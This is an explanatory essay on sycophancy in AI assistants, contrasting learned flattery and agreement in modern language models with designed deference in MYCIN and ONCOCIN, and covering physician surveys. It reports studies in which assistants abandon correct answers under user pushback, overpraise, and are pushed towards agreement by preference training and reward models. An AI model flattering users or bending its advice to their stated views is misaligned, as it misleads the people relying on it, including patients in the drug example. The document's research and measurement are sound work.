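# Sycophancy in AI Assistants: What Designers Chose and What Training Produced

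## What deference means and how to tell design from training

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to defer to their users. They leave decisions to the user, they praise, and some drop a correct answer when the user prefers a wrong one. Researchers call the objectionable part of this deference sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In the 1970s and 1980s, long before today's assistants, researchers built consultation systems, which took the facts of a case from a professional and returned advice. One of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on treating infections. These systems also deferred to their users, but in different ways, and comparing them with today's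 assistants helps separate the deference that designers chose from the deference that training produced.

Suppose a doctor treating a serious infection favours drug B, but the laboratory report shows that the bacterium resists B and that drug A would work. The doctor enters the case, including the report, into an adviser program and mentions preferring B.

### Authority, manner and content

Deference in authority means that the system leaves the final decision to the user, whatever it advises. The program recommends drug A, but the doctor can still prescribe B. Deference in manner means that the system is polite, warm, hedging or flattering, whatever it advises. The program might praise the doctor's careful work-up and then recommend A. Deference in content means that the advice itself changes to match what the user believes or wants. If the doctor says she favors B, the program recommends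 B, or presents the choice as closer than it would have if she had not stated a preference.

A system can have any one of these without the others. A program that prints "Drug A" with no courtesies and leaves the decision to the doctor defers only in authority. A hospital ordering system that makes the same recommendation but blocks the release of drug B, with apologies and compliments, defers only in manner. An automatic dispenser defers only in content if it counts the doctor's preference as a reason to choose drug B, displays "Drug B" without a polite word and releases the drug before anyone can object. Nobody would want that dispenser, because it repeats the doctor's mistake and gives the doctor no chance to correct it.

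Hedging can be a matter of manner or of content. "Drug A, though you know this patient best" is a matter of manner only if it leaves the doctor as confident in A as a blunt answer would have. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells a boss who is convinced it will succeed that there is still hope. That hedge is a matter of content because the employee has moved part of the way towards the boss's view, even without endorsing it.

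Manner and content also vary separately in working models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues point out in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) that a model may disagree with a user and still overpraise, or agree without praising. They measured praise against the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability, and found too much of it in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on moral reasoning but in only 0.3% of its answers on chemistry. Their earlier paper, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), used cases such as a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, where the model may call the user brilliant, answer 5, or do both. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) over examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it. Adding that difference back while the model was running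 increased the behaviour and left the other nearly unchanged. These results are evidence against a single "please the user" mechanism, although the main experiments used simple, templated questions and open models of moderate size.

### What researchers call sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to ancient Athens and its rules on exporting figs. It came to describe people who used false accusations for personal advantage. That meaning assumes a motive, but research on language models mostly uses the word for a pattern in what models produce, without assuming one.

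*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and separated sycophancy towards the user's positions from sycophancy towards the user as a person, which correspond roughly to deference in content and in manner. Of these papers, 44 dealt with open agreement with a checkable error and only 12 with open praise of the user's abilities or character. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem, though they differed widely over which behaviours qualify. The experts rated changing a correct position to an incorrect one after the user pushes back, a form of capitulation, as the most sycophantic behaviour. They also rated unwarranted praise as highly sycophantic, but rated deference that showed only in tone or in withheld criticism close to neutral.

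The double meaning causes practical problems. Ye and colleagues report that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model covered by one benchmark, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic covered by another, which tests emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. Both results can be correct, so readers learn little from a developer's announcement that a new model is "less sycophantic" unless the developer says which behaviour decreased. Deference in authority, such as leaving a prescription to the doctor who must sign it, is not sycophancy at all.

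A change in the advice is sycophantic only when the doctor's opinion shifts it more than the opinion's value as evidence justifies. Botas and colleagues note that a patient who comes to believe a doctor's diagnosis is not flattering the doctor, because the diagnosis is evidence. In the drug case, switching to B may be right if the doctor says that the patient once reacted badly to drug A. Even a bare "I favour B" could be weak evidence, because the doctor has examined the patient.

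### How the two kinds of adviser are built

A rule-based system reaches conclusions by applying IF-THEN rules written by people. For the drug case, the rules might be: IF the bacterium resists drug B, THEN drug B is unsuitable; IF drug B is unsuitable AND the patient has no allergy to drug A, THEN recommend drug A. When the facts of the case meet every condition in a rule's IF part, the program records the THEN part as a new fact. That fact may satisfy a condition in another rule, and the chain ends in a recommendation. The doctor's preference can affect the outcome only if somebody wrote a rule that mentions it.

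Developers train an assistant to answer rather than writing its answers as rules. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard sequence of three stages. Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, which can continue a document plausibly but is poor at conversation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts paired with good answers. In the third stage, preference training, the model learns from judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers often train a separate reward model on those judgments to score answers, then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Some developers add further stages, such as training on tasks with checkable solutions. After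 release, developers can still steer the model with a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation to instruct it.

In the drug case, an assistant receives the laboratory report and the doctor's preference as one stretch of text, with no separate place for the facts. How much each phrase affects the answer depends on billions of numbers set during training, which can't be read like a list of rules.

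### Four origins of a behaviour

Designers may have chosen the behaviour. When a consultation program displays its recommendation and leaves the prescription to the doctor, its builders designed it to do that. Similarly, an assistant may be courteous because its system prompt includes an instruction to be courteous.

A behaviour may instead be a by-product of a trait that designers chose. In a clear example unrelated to deference, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. A reward meant to mark good answers in that style also favoured metaphors with creatures in them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and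 further training spread the habit to other settings. Training for warmth can have a more serious by-product. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. When users stated a false belief, the warm versions made errors 11 percentage points more often than the originals. So although researchers can adjust praise and agreement separately inside a model, ordinary training for a pleasant manner can also change the content of its answers.

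Models also learn behaviours that nobody specified, from data or reward. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer the one that takes the user's side, preference training will favour taking the user's side. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues disagree and attribute sycophancy mostly to earlier training data. Under either explanation, the behaviour would be learned and unspecified.

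Finally, a developer may discover a behaviour and keep it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, reports that the 11 models it tested affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In its experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that looked only at those ratings would be tempted to keep the behaviour. But companies sometimes remove it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

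Design and accident are hard to separate when a behaviour is a by-product of a design choice, or when developers notice an accidental behaviour and keep it. Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends drug B to please the doctor. If its developers trained it to be warm and the agreement was a side effect, they chose the cause but not the agreement itself, though the result is hardly surprising once experiments on warmth have been published. If they saw the agreement in testing and released the assistant because doctors rated it highly, they turned an accident into a decision without changing the program. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users describe sycophancy as a by-product of training and others as a deliberate choice to keep people engaged. Both could be right about the same behaviour at different times.

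Even purely learned behaviours result partly from people's decisions. Someone chose to collect ratings, decided what the raters would see, and trained the model towards high scores. Yang and colleagues object that blaming sycophancy on human preferences makes users look like its source and takes attention away from developers' choices about data. That objection is fair, but choosing an objective does not mean choosing every behaviour that scores well on it. It is more useful to ask whether anyone specified the behaviour, or knew of it and left it in place.

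### Four tests of origin

The simplest way to check whether a behaviour was designed is to look for an instruction that asks for it. This nearly settles the question for a rule-based system, because the rules are the program. If no rule mentions the doctor's preference, the preference cannot change the drug. For an assistant, the system prompt and the developer's published guidelines show what the developer wanted when they were written, but not what caused the behaviour. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that when OpenAI published the system prompt of its coding tool Codex, readers found an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins or various other creatures unless clearly relevant. Someone who knew only that goblins appeared in both the prompt and the model's answers might have blamed the prompt, which was there to suppress them. Failing to find an instruction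 also proves little, since learned behaviours and by-products don't come from one.

Another test holds the facts fixed, changes only the user's stated opinion and checks whether the advice moves. The doctor submits the same laboratory report three times, once favouring A, once favouring B and once saying nothing. This detects deference in content directly, provided that tone and evidence stay the same across versions. Botas and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims in which the user sounded more or less convinced, removed prompts that brought in new evidence, and had other language models judge the confidence expressed in each prompt, *v*, and in each response, *c*. For each claim they then fitted a line:

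logit(*c*) = α + β · logit(*v*)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so going from 95% to 99% is a much larger change on this scale than going from 50% to 55%. The slope β is how much the answer shifts on this scale for each step in the user's stance, and the score is the average slope times 100. In August 2026, the leading models' scores for conversational prompts ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that relied on the doubtful claim, with Claude Fable 5 rising to 19.

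A model that shifts its advice towards the user's view may be giving too much weight to whatever the text asserts, rather than seeking the user's approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim when it came from the user, and did so far more often when it came from an apparently reliable source. Telling them that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. Training on approval could still have created the habit, since the habit need not depend on who reads a given answer. A small shift towards the user is not always good, either. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also accepted a credible source only 27% of the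 time, against 98%. In the drug case, such a model might resist the doctor's mistake and then ignore a corrected laboratory report.

Researchers can look for causes by removing an instruction or a training stage and seeing what remains. Instructions are easy to test, because researchers can run the same model with and without the line in its system prompt. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) did this with two models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the warmth study. They found that just asking for warmth also raised errors, though less, and less consistently, than training for it. Training stages are harder to test, because most companies release only the finished model. Yang and colleagues used three open model families whose developers had published versions saved after each stage, and compared sycophancy before and after preference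 training. If a behaviour is already present before a stage, that stage did not introduce it, though it may still have strengthened it. Preference training may also have affected the earlier versions indirectly, because many of the SFT examples in these families came from other companies' models that had already gone through it.

The last test is to raise the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards high-scoring answers. One way, which needs no retraining, is to draw N answers from the model, score them with a reward model and keep the best. A larger N means more pressure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compared how reward models scored answers that agreed with a user's false belief and answers that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew,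 agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

A rising curve is good evidence that the reward favours the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the raters were being kind to the user, shared the user's mistake or liked something else that agreeing answers tend to have. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the reward doesn't favour it, because selection can only choose among the answers the model produces. If the assistant recommends drug B in all N attempts, selection can't produce a recommendation for drug A, however strongly the reward favours it. The test doesn't apply to a hand-written rule-based system, because no score pushes its advice in any direction, and any bias towards the doctor's choice would have to be in the rules.

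## How rule-based consultation systems reached their advice

MYCIN's builders at Stanford described the program in enough detail for readers to check both its rules and how it collected facts for a bias towards the doctor's view. The program had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, most of them drawn from specialists in infectious disease.

### A MYCIN consultation

Doctors used MYCIN by answering its questions at a terminal. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The program asked for his age and sex, where the sample came from and what the laboratory had identified. The doctor didn't yet know what the bacterium was, so the program asked about its stain and shape. Later it asked how the bacterium had probably entered the body, and the doctor typed "GI (6)", meaning the gut, with a certainty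 of 6 out of 10. After more questions, the program listed four possible identities, including *E. coli*. It recommended gentamicin, a single drug that would cover all four, and calculated the dose from the patient's weight.

The questions came from backward chaining, in which a program starts from what it has to decide and works back to the facts it needs. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that every consultation began with one goal rule. The rule was, in outline, IF some organism requires treatment, and the program has considered organisms that the cultures may have missed, THEN list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To test the first condition, the program looked for rules about when an organism requires treatment. Under one rule, an organism required treatment if it was associated with significant disease. Under another, an organism was probably significant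 if it came from a normally sterile site, such as blood. No rule could work out where a sample had come from, so the program asked the doctor.

MYCIN handled laboratory facts and clinical judgements differently. For facts the laboratory might have reported, the program asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first and asked the doctor only if they couldn't settle the question. The doctor's judgement was therefore a last resort, although the rules still had gaps in 1975. For example, no rule could determine whether the dose of a drug was adequate, so the program had to ask.

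For each likely organism, the program retrieved a list of drugs with the probability that each would work. Colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin each had a probability of 0.96 against *Pseudomonas*, based on records from Stanford's microbiology laboratory. If the laboratory had tested the patient's own bacterium, that result replaced the general figure. The program then tried to cover all the likely organisms with as few drugs as possible and checked for reasons not to give them, such as the patient being too young for tetracycline.

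### Certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's rules were uncertain, so each carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (the conclusion is definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Shortliffe gives a rule with a factor of 0.8: IF the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, THEN it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. If the three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the program takes the lowest, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

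Two rules may support the same conclusion. If the first gives it a certainty of X and the second a certainty of Y, the program combines them as follows:

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

If the first rule contributes 0.6 and the second 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. A modified formula handled conflicting evidence.

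The formula for combining certainty factors has no term for overlap, so two rules that rest on the same observation count as separate evidence. Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's theoretical and practical limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and favoured belief networks, which follow probability theory.

### WHY and HOW

The doctor could reply to any question by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows a session in which the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was testing and listed the conditions already met separately from the one still open. When the doctor typed WHY again, it displayed the next rule in the chain, which needed the first rule's conclusion.

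HOW went in the other direction, from a finding back to its source. When the doctor asked how the program had established that the bacterium could live with or without oxygen, it cited a rule and a certainty of 0.8. When the doctor asked the same about the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question. The doctor could therefore tell which findings the program had inferred and which it had taken from the doctor's own answers. The doctor could also change an answer, and the program would discard its conclusions and run the case again.

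### Where the doctor's opinion could enter

A doctor's mere preference for drug B could not affect MYCIN's recommendation. Shortliffe's criteria for choosing a drug don't include the doctor's preference, and neither do those that Clancey gives for a later version in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*. The doctor couldn't even mention a preference during the questioning, because MYCIN accepted only answers to its own questions. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, explains that they chose backward chaining largely to avoid having to interpret free English. They regretted that doctors couldn't volunteer information, but this restriction also kept out doctors' preferences. MYCIN's resistance to those preferences was therefore partly a by-product of the decision to avoid interpreting free English.

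The doctor's opinion of the facts could strongly influence MYCIN's advice. The program treated an answer as certain unless the doctor attached a number showing how certain it was. If the doctor entered the bacterium's identity without a number, the program ruled out every other identity and did not need to test the entry against its rules. Later rules treated inferred and typed values the same way because the program kept the source of each value in a separate record.

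The certainty a doctor stated could also change the result. In the Enterobacteriaceae example, a doctor who rated the rod shape at 3 out of 10 rather than 8 would have reduced the certainty of the conclusion from 0.48 to 0.24. A rating of 2 would have stopped the rule from applying, because MYCIN treated any condition at 0.2 or below as unmet. A rating of 10 would have changed nothing, since the 0.6 for "aerobic" would still have been the lowest figure.

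Some of MYCIN's questions came close to asking for an opinion about treatment. If its rules couldn't determine whether an earlier drug had worked, it asked the doctor, and the answer could affect how it ranked that drug. It might also ask whether there was evidence of meningitis, a diagnosis that excluded vancomycin and several other drugs under the rules of the time. A doctor determined to use vancomycin could have answered no. MYCIN couldn't tell whether an answer reflected what the doctor had observed or what the doctor wanted, but it used the answer only as evidence about the patient.

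There was one exception. Shortliffe writes that MYCIN did not insist on a change if the doctor had already begun a drug that might work, even if it would otherwise have recommended another. He compares this to what human consultants do. Clancey likewise lists the desire to continue current therapy among the criteria for ranking drugs. For two identical patients, MYCIN could therefore recommend drug B to a doctor who had already started it and drug A to a doctor who had only considered B. The designers chose this deference in the content of the advice, but they limited it to drugs that might work, so MYCIN would not have kept recommending drug B if a laboratory report showed resistance to it.

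After MYCIN made its recommendation, the doctor could challenge it in limited ways. In the later version, the doctor could reject a drug and ask for the next best choice. Clancey shows a case in which a doctor rejected chloramphenicol and the program produced an alternative, which it labelled "substantially inferior" to its first recommendation. The doctor could also enter a rival prescription. In another of Clancey's examples, the program found no medical objection to the doctor's drugs but rated them below its own and kept its original advice, because one of the doctor's drugs was only a third choice against one of the likely organisms.

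Clancey adds in a footnote that such comparisons should be phrased as positively as possible to avoid irritating the user, which is a deliberate choice of deference in manner. He also expected doctors who disagreed with the program's criteria to feel free to reject its results, which is deference to their authority.

### How good MYCIN's advice was

An early evaluation of MYCIN, on infections of the blood, was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases,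 a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

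| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
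| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first in the judges' ratings, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The treatment patients actually received satisfied most judges in seven cases, the same number as MYCIN's, though the hospital's doctors often prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. The study is also limited as evidence about deference, because the case summaries stopped before treatment began and no doctor with an opinion about the case entered the facts. It therefore tested MYCIN's advice only on facts presented neutrally.

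### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely with patients. Its builders stopped partly because two of their infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and they had become more interested in designing a better system. But the program worked, and by their account they could have tried it in a clinic with little extra effort. They didn't because they expected doctors to reject it on practical grounds.

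MYCIN's developers doubted that doctors felt any need for it. There was evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most seemed satisfied with how they chose them. Using MYCIN would also have interrupted a doctor's working day. The doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers, many of which only copied laboratory results already held on other Stanford computers. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could take between 30 minutes and an hour.

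This was a forecast, since no clinic ever tried MYCIN. The list doesn't include doctors taking offence at being contradicted. The builders had stopped developing the program by late 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its rules out of date.

### ONCOCIN

The same group chose its next problem with these obstacles in mind. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in clinical trials, where doctors must follow a written plan, or protocol. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, describes protocols of 40 to 60 pages, with 30 to 60 of them in use at a major centre. No doctor could remember them all, but busy doctors often relied on memory anyway. Doctors clearly needed help, and much of the knowledge the system required was already written down.

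ONCOCIN entered limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic in May 1981. Doctors there already filled in a paper form at each visit, and the program replaced it with a screen laid out the same way. They could enter findings in any order and leave most fields blank, but the program required blood counts and any recent radiation treatment. As the doctor typed, a separate part of the program applied the rules to the new data, so the recommendation was usually ready when the doctor finished. A session took 5 to 7 minutes. The program later also printed the visit notes, so the doctor didn't have to dictate them.

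MYCIN had controlled the conversation, while ONCOCIN let doctors control much of it. Doctors had more say over which facts the program received, but there was still no field in which a doctor's preferred treatment counted as evidence. ONCOCIN's rules came mostly from the protocols and did not use certainty weights. For example, one rule set the dose at 75% of the previous dose when treatment resumed after an interrupted cycle and the blood counts did not require a reduction.

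The doctor could accept the recommendation or modify it, and the program recorded any change. Training sessions stressed that the doctor made the final decision. Some of the medical protocols behind the program also left hard cases to the doctor's judgment, with instructions only to "consider" a substitute if a drug proved too toxic.

The first users of ONCOCIN complained that they had to justify even trivial changes of dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. The team's oncologists then defined a range for each drug within which differences were insignificant, and the program stopped asking about them. The builders also changed the program to repeat the dose from the previous visit if it fell within the range the program had calculated. As with MYCIN's preference for drugs already begun, the doctor's earlier decision changed the recommendation, within limits the designers had set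 in advance. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the team also ran formal studies of how the program affected doctors' attitudes, their record-keeping and the quality of their treatment decisions, and was experimenting with a version that would comment on the doctor's own plan.

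## What doctors said they would accept

While the Stanford group was preparing ONCOCIN for the clinic, it surveyed doctors about what they would want from a consultation system. Randy Teach, an educational psychologist who joined the project in 1980, ran the survey with Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN. The doctors' answers mainly concern deference in authority.

Until then, most claims about doctors' resistance to computers came from personal experience. Some writers thought doctors saw decision aids as a threat to their jobs and professional standing. The few earlier surveys, which Teach and Shortliffe (1981) review in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, had mixed results. A 1968 survey found that doctors had little interest in computers. Startsman and Robinson found supportive attitudes in 1972. Melhorn and colleagues got almost identical results in a 1979 follow-up, but warned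 that doctors might be reluctant to accept computers in clinical work. None of these surveys examined what a consultation program would have to do for doctors to accept it.

### The survey and its results

Teach and Shortliffe surveyed two groups of doctors. The first had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and 85 of them (90%) filled in the questionnaire. The second was a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors in the surrounding community, of whom 61 replied. Of the 146 doctors who responded, 46% had no experience with computers, and 22% had a great deal, including designing systems.

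The questionnaire had three scales. The first covered the acceptability of eight real or imagined uses of computers, from keeping medical records to standing in for doctors in areas that had too few. The second, the expectations scale, had 17 statements about how consultation systems would affect medicine. The third, the demands scale, had 15 statements about what such systems should be able to do. For each statement on the second and third scales, doctors chose one of five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which the researchers converted to ratings from −2 to +2. On the demands scale, a positive rating meant that doctors thought a capability important. On the expectations scale, the signs were reversed, so a positive rating meant that doctors thought an effect unlikely.

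On average, doctors accepted 5.5 of the eight uses, and five of the uses each had more than 80% support. Doctors accepted aids to their practice more readily than programs that would take over work they had traditionally done themselves. Surgeons were the most reluctant, accepting 4.4 uses on average, compared with 6.0 for doctors in medical fields such as pediatrics. Teach and Shortliffe saw the same pattern in other technologies. Doctors had welcomed the CT scanner, which gave them better information and left them to manage the patient. They had resisted programs that took a patient's history, even though they were accurate. The researchers suspected that doctors felt these programs intruded on their role.

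Doctors' expectations were mostly mildly favourable. They thought it unlikely that consultation systems would reduce the need for specialists (0.99) or waste doctors' time (1.05). But they leaned towards expecting more government control of medicine (−0.26), patients blaming the program for errors (−0.23) and higher costs (−0.14). Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors did not fear for their jobs or prestige. The ratings support this better for jobs than for prestige, because ratings of the statement that these systems would threaten a doctor's self-image averaged only 0.32, close to neutral.

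The table gives the doctors' ratings of all 15 demands. The last column is the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings varied.

| A consultation system should... | Average rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| explain its decisions to doctors | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 | 0.99 |
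| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| show common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate doctors' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| respond to voice commands and not require typing | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| greatly reduce what doctors must learn and remember | −0.08 | 1.34 |
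| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

Explanation came first among doctors' demands, and they agreed on it most closely. Making a program the standard for acceptable practice came last. That item comes closest to deference in authority, because a doctor who prescribed something other than what the program advised could face a charge of bad practice. By rejecting it, doctors kept their freedom to disagree with the program, although no item directly concerned who should make the final decision.

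The two statements about accuracy got low ratings, but both demanded perfection, so a doctor could disagree with them and still want a program to be right nearly all the time. Teach and Shortliffe took the ratings to mean that doctors would accept a program as good as a human expert. Doctors were also divided on whether a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis. The average rating was −0.45 with a spread of 1.31, which is possible only if at least about one doctor in eight agreed. The survey doesn't show that doctors valued explanation above accuracy, because they never had to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did.

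### Would doctors reject dogmatic advice?

Teach and Shortliffe thought the demand ratings made it clear that "physicians will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", however accurate it was. In their recommendations, they said only that doctors would probably reject such a system.

None of the 15 demands mentioned dogmatic advice, so the conclusion that doctors would reject it is an inference from their high rating for explanation. The inference is plausible if "dogmatic" means giving advice without reasons, since doctors who want reasons will presumably dislike a program that gives none. But people often use things that lack a feature they would like. Doctors rated being able to use a system anywhere almost as highly as explanation, so by the same reasoning they would reject any program that ran only on a fixed terminal. They might have done so, but an importance rating isn't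 enough to establish that.

"Dogmatic" can also describe a blunt or insistent tone, and in that sense it concerns deference in manner. No survey item covered courtesy, praise or hedging. For the doctor who favours drug B, a program could print "Drug A. The laboratory found that the bacterium resists drug B." This blunt reply would meet the doctors' first demand because it gives the reason. A designer who softened the wording because of this survey would have gone beyond what the doctors told the researchers.

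No item proposed that a program should agree with the doctor, which would be deference in content. The closest item proposed that a program should simulate doctors' thought processes. That concerns how the program reasons, and two doctors who reason in much the same way can still disagree about a patient.

The explanations the builders had in mind would have worked against deference in content. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that were "understandable and persuasive", and a program has no need to persuade a doctor whose opinion it has adopted. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's builders list persuasion among their reasons for wanting a program to explain itself. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand a recommendation before acting on it, and sometimes they need convincing. Shortliffe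 and Clancey, in *Anticipating the Second Decade*, add that explanations allow users to decide whether to follow the advice. Explanation therefore supports deference in authority, because doctors can better exercise their right to decide when they can see the program's reasons.

The survey doesn't show whether doctors would have liked being agreed with. Teach and Shortliffe collected opinions about features in general, and no doctor rated advice that took the doctor's side. Few people would say on a survey that they want flattery, but they may still rate it highly when they get it, as people did with sycophantic answers in the experiments described earlier.

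### How far the answers reach

The survey recorded what doctors said they wanted, which may differ from what they would have used. Shortliffe and Clancey separate the two in their list of seven steps for evaluating a medical consultation system. One step is to show that doctors return to a program they are free to ignore, and another that they follow its advice. They knew of no system that had passed all seven steps, and researchers had tested most systems only for the quality of their decisions.

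Newer surveys have the same gap. In *Factors Influencing Health Workers' Acceptance of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a Thai study, participants had only watched a video of a proposed system when 70 of them (79%) said they would definitely use it if it were available.

All 146 doctors came from a single tutorial or from the neighbourhood of one medical centre. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they can't generalise with certainty to doctors across the country, yet in their recommendations they see "no reason to assume" that a national survey would have come out very differently. The footnote's caution is more justified, because expectations differed between groups and 59% of the doctors who received the questionnaire by post never returned it. Doctors who had signed up for the tutorial had more favourable expectations than the others, as did academics compared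 with doctors in private practice. The ranking of demands is more reliable, because the researchers found no comparable differences between groups on that scale.

A later and larger survey, *Why doctors don't use computers*, covered 148 medical students, 141 residents and 644 practising physicians. The physicians recognised that computers could improve care but worried about government and hospital control, privacy, and legal and ethical problems. These views roughly match the expectations Teach and Shortliffe recorded. Practising physicians were also more concerned than students and residents about what computers might do to their professional role, which is another reason not to rely too much on a sample drawn from around a university.

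The investigators also had an interest in the result, since Shortliffe built systems of this kind. He and Teach chose the items to represent the design issues that experts in the field were then considering. Doctors could put explanation first only because it was on the list, and the scale gave them no way to record anything they wanted that was not on it.

The tutorial is another reason for caution. Its speakers were 15 doctors and computer scientists who were developing consultation systems themselves. Half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and their average demand rating had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, with the order of the items unchanged. Teach and Shortliffe thought the doctors had gained new insight into what computers could do. The doctors may also have picked up the speakers' ambitions. Explanation already ranked first before the tutorial, so the tutorial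 can't account for its place, but the rise suggests that the doctors' demands depended partly on what builders had told them was possible.

### Do explanations make advice more acceptable?

Testing whether explanations change how people respond to advice takes an experiment, because a survey can establish only that people want them. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was little evidence on whether explanations had this effect, even though designers regarded explanation as one of the most important capabilities of an expert system. They asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated system that diagnosed problems in audits, and measured how explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions.

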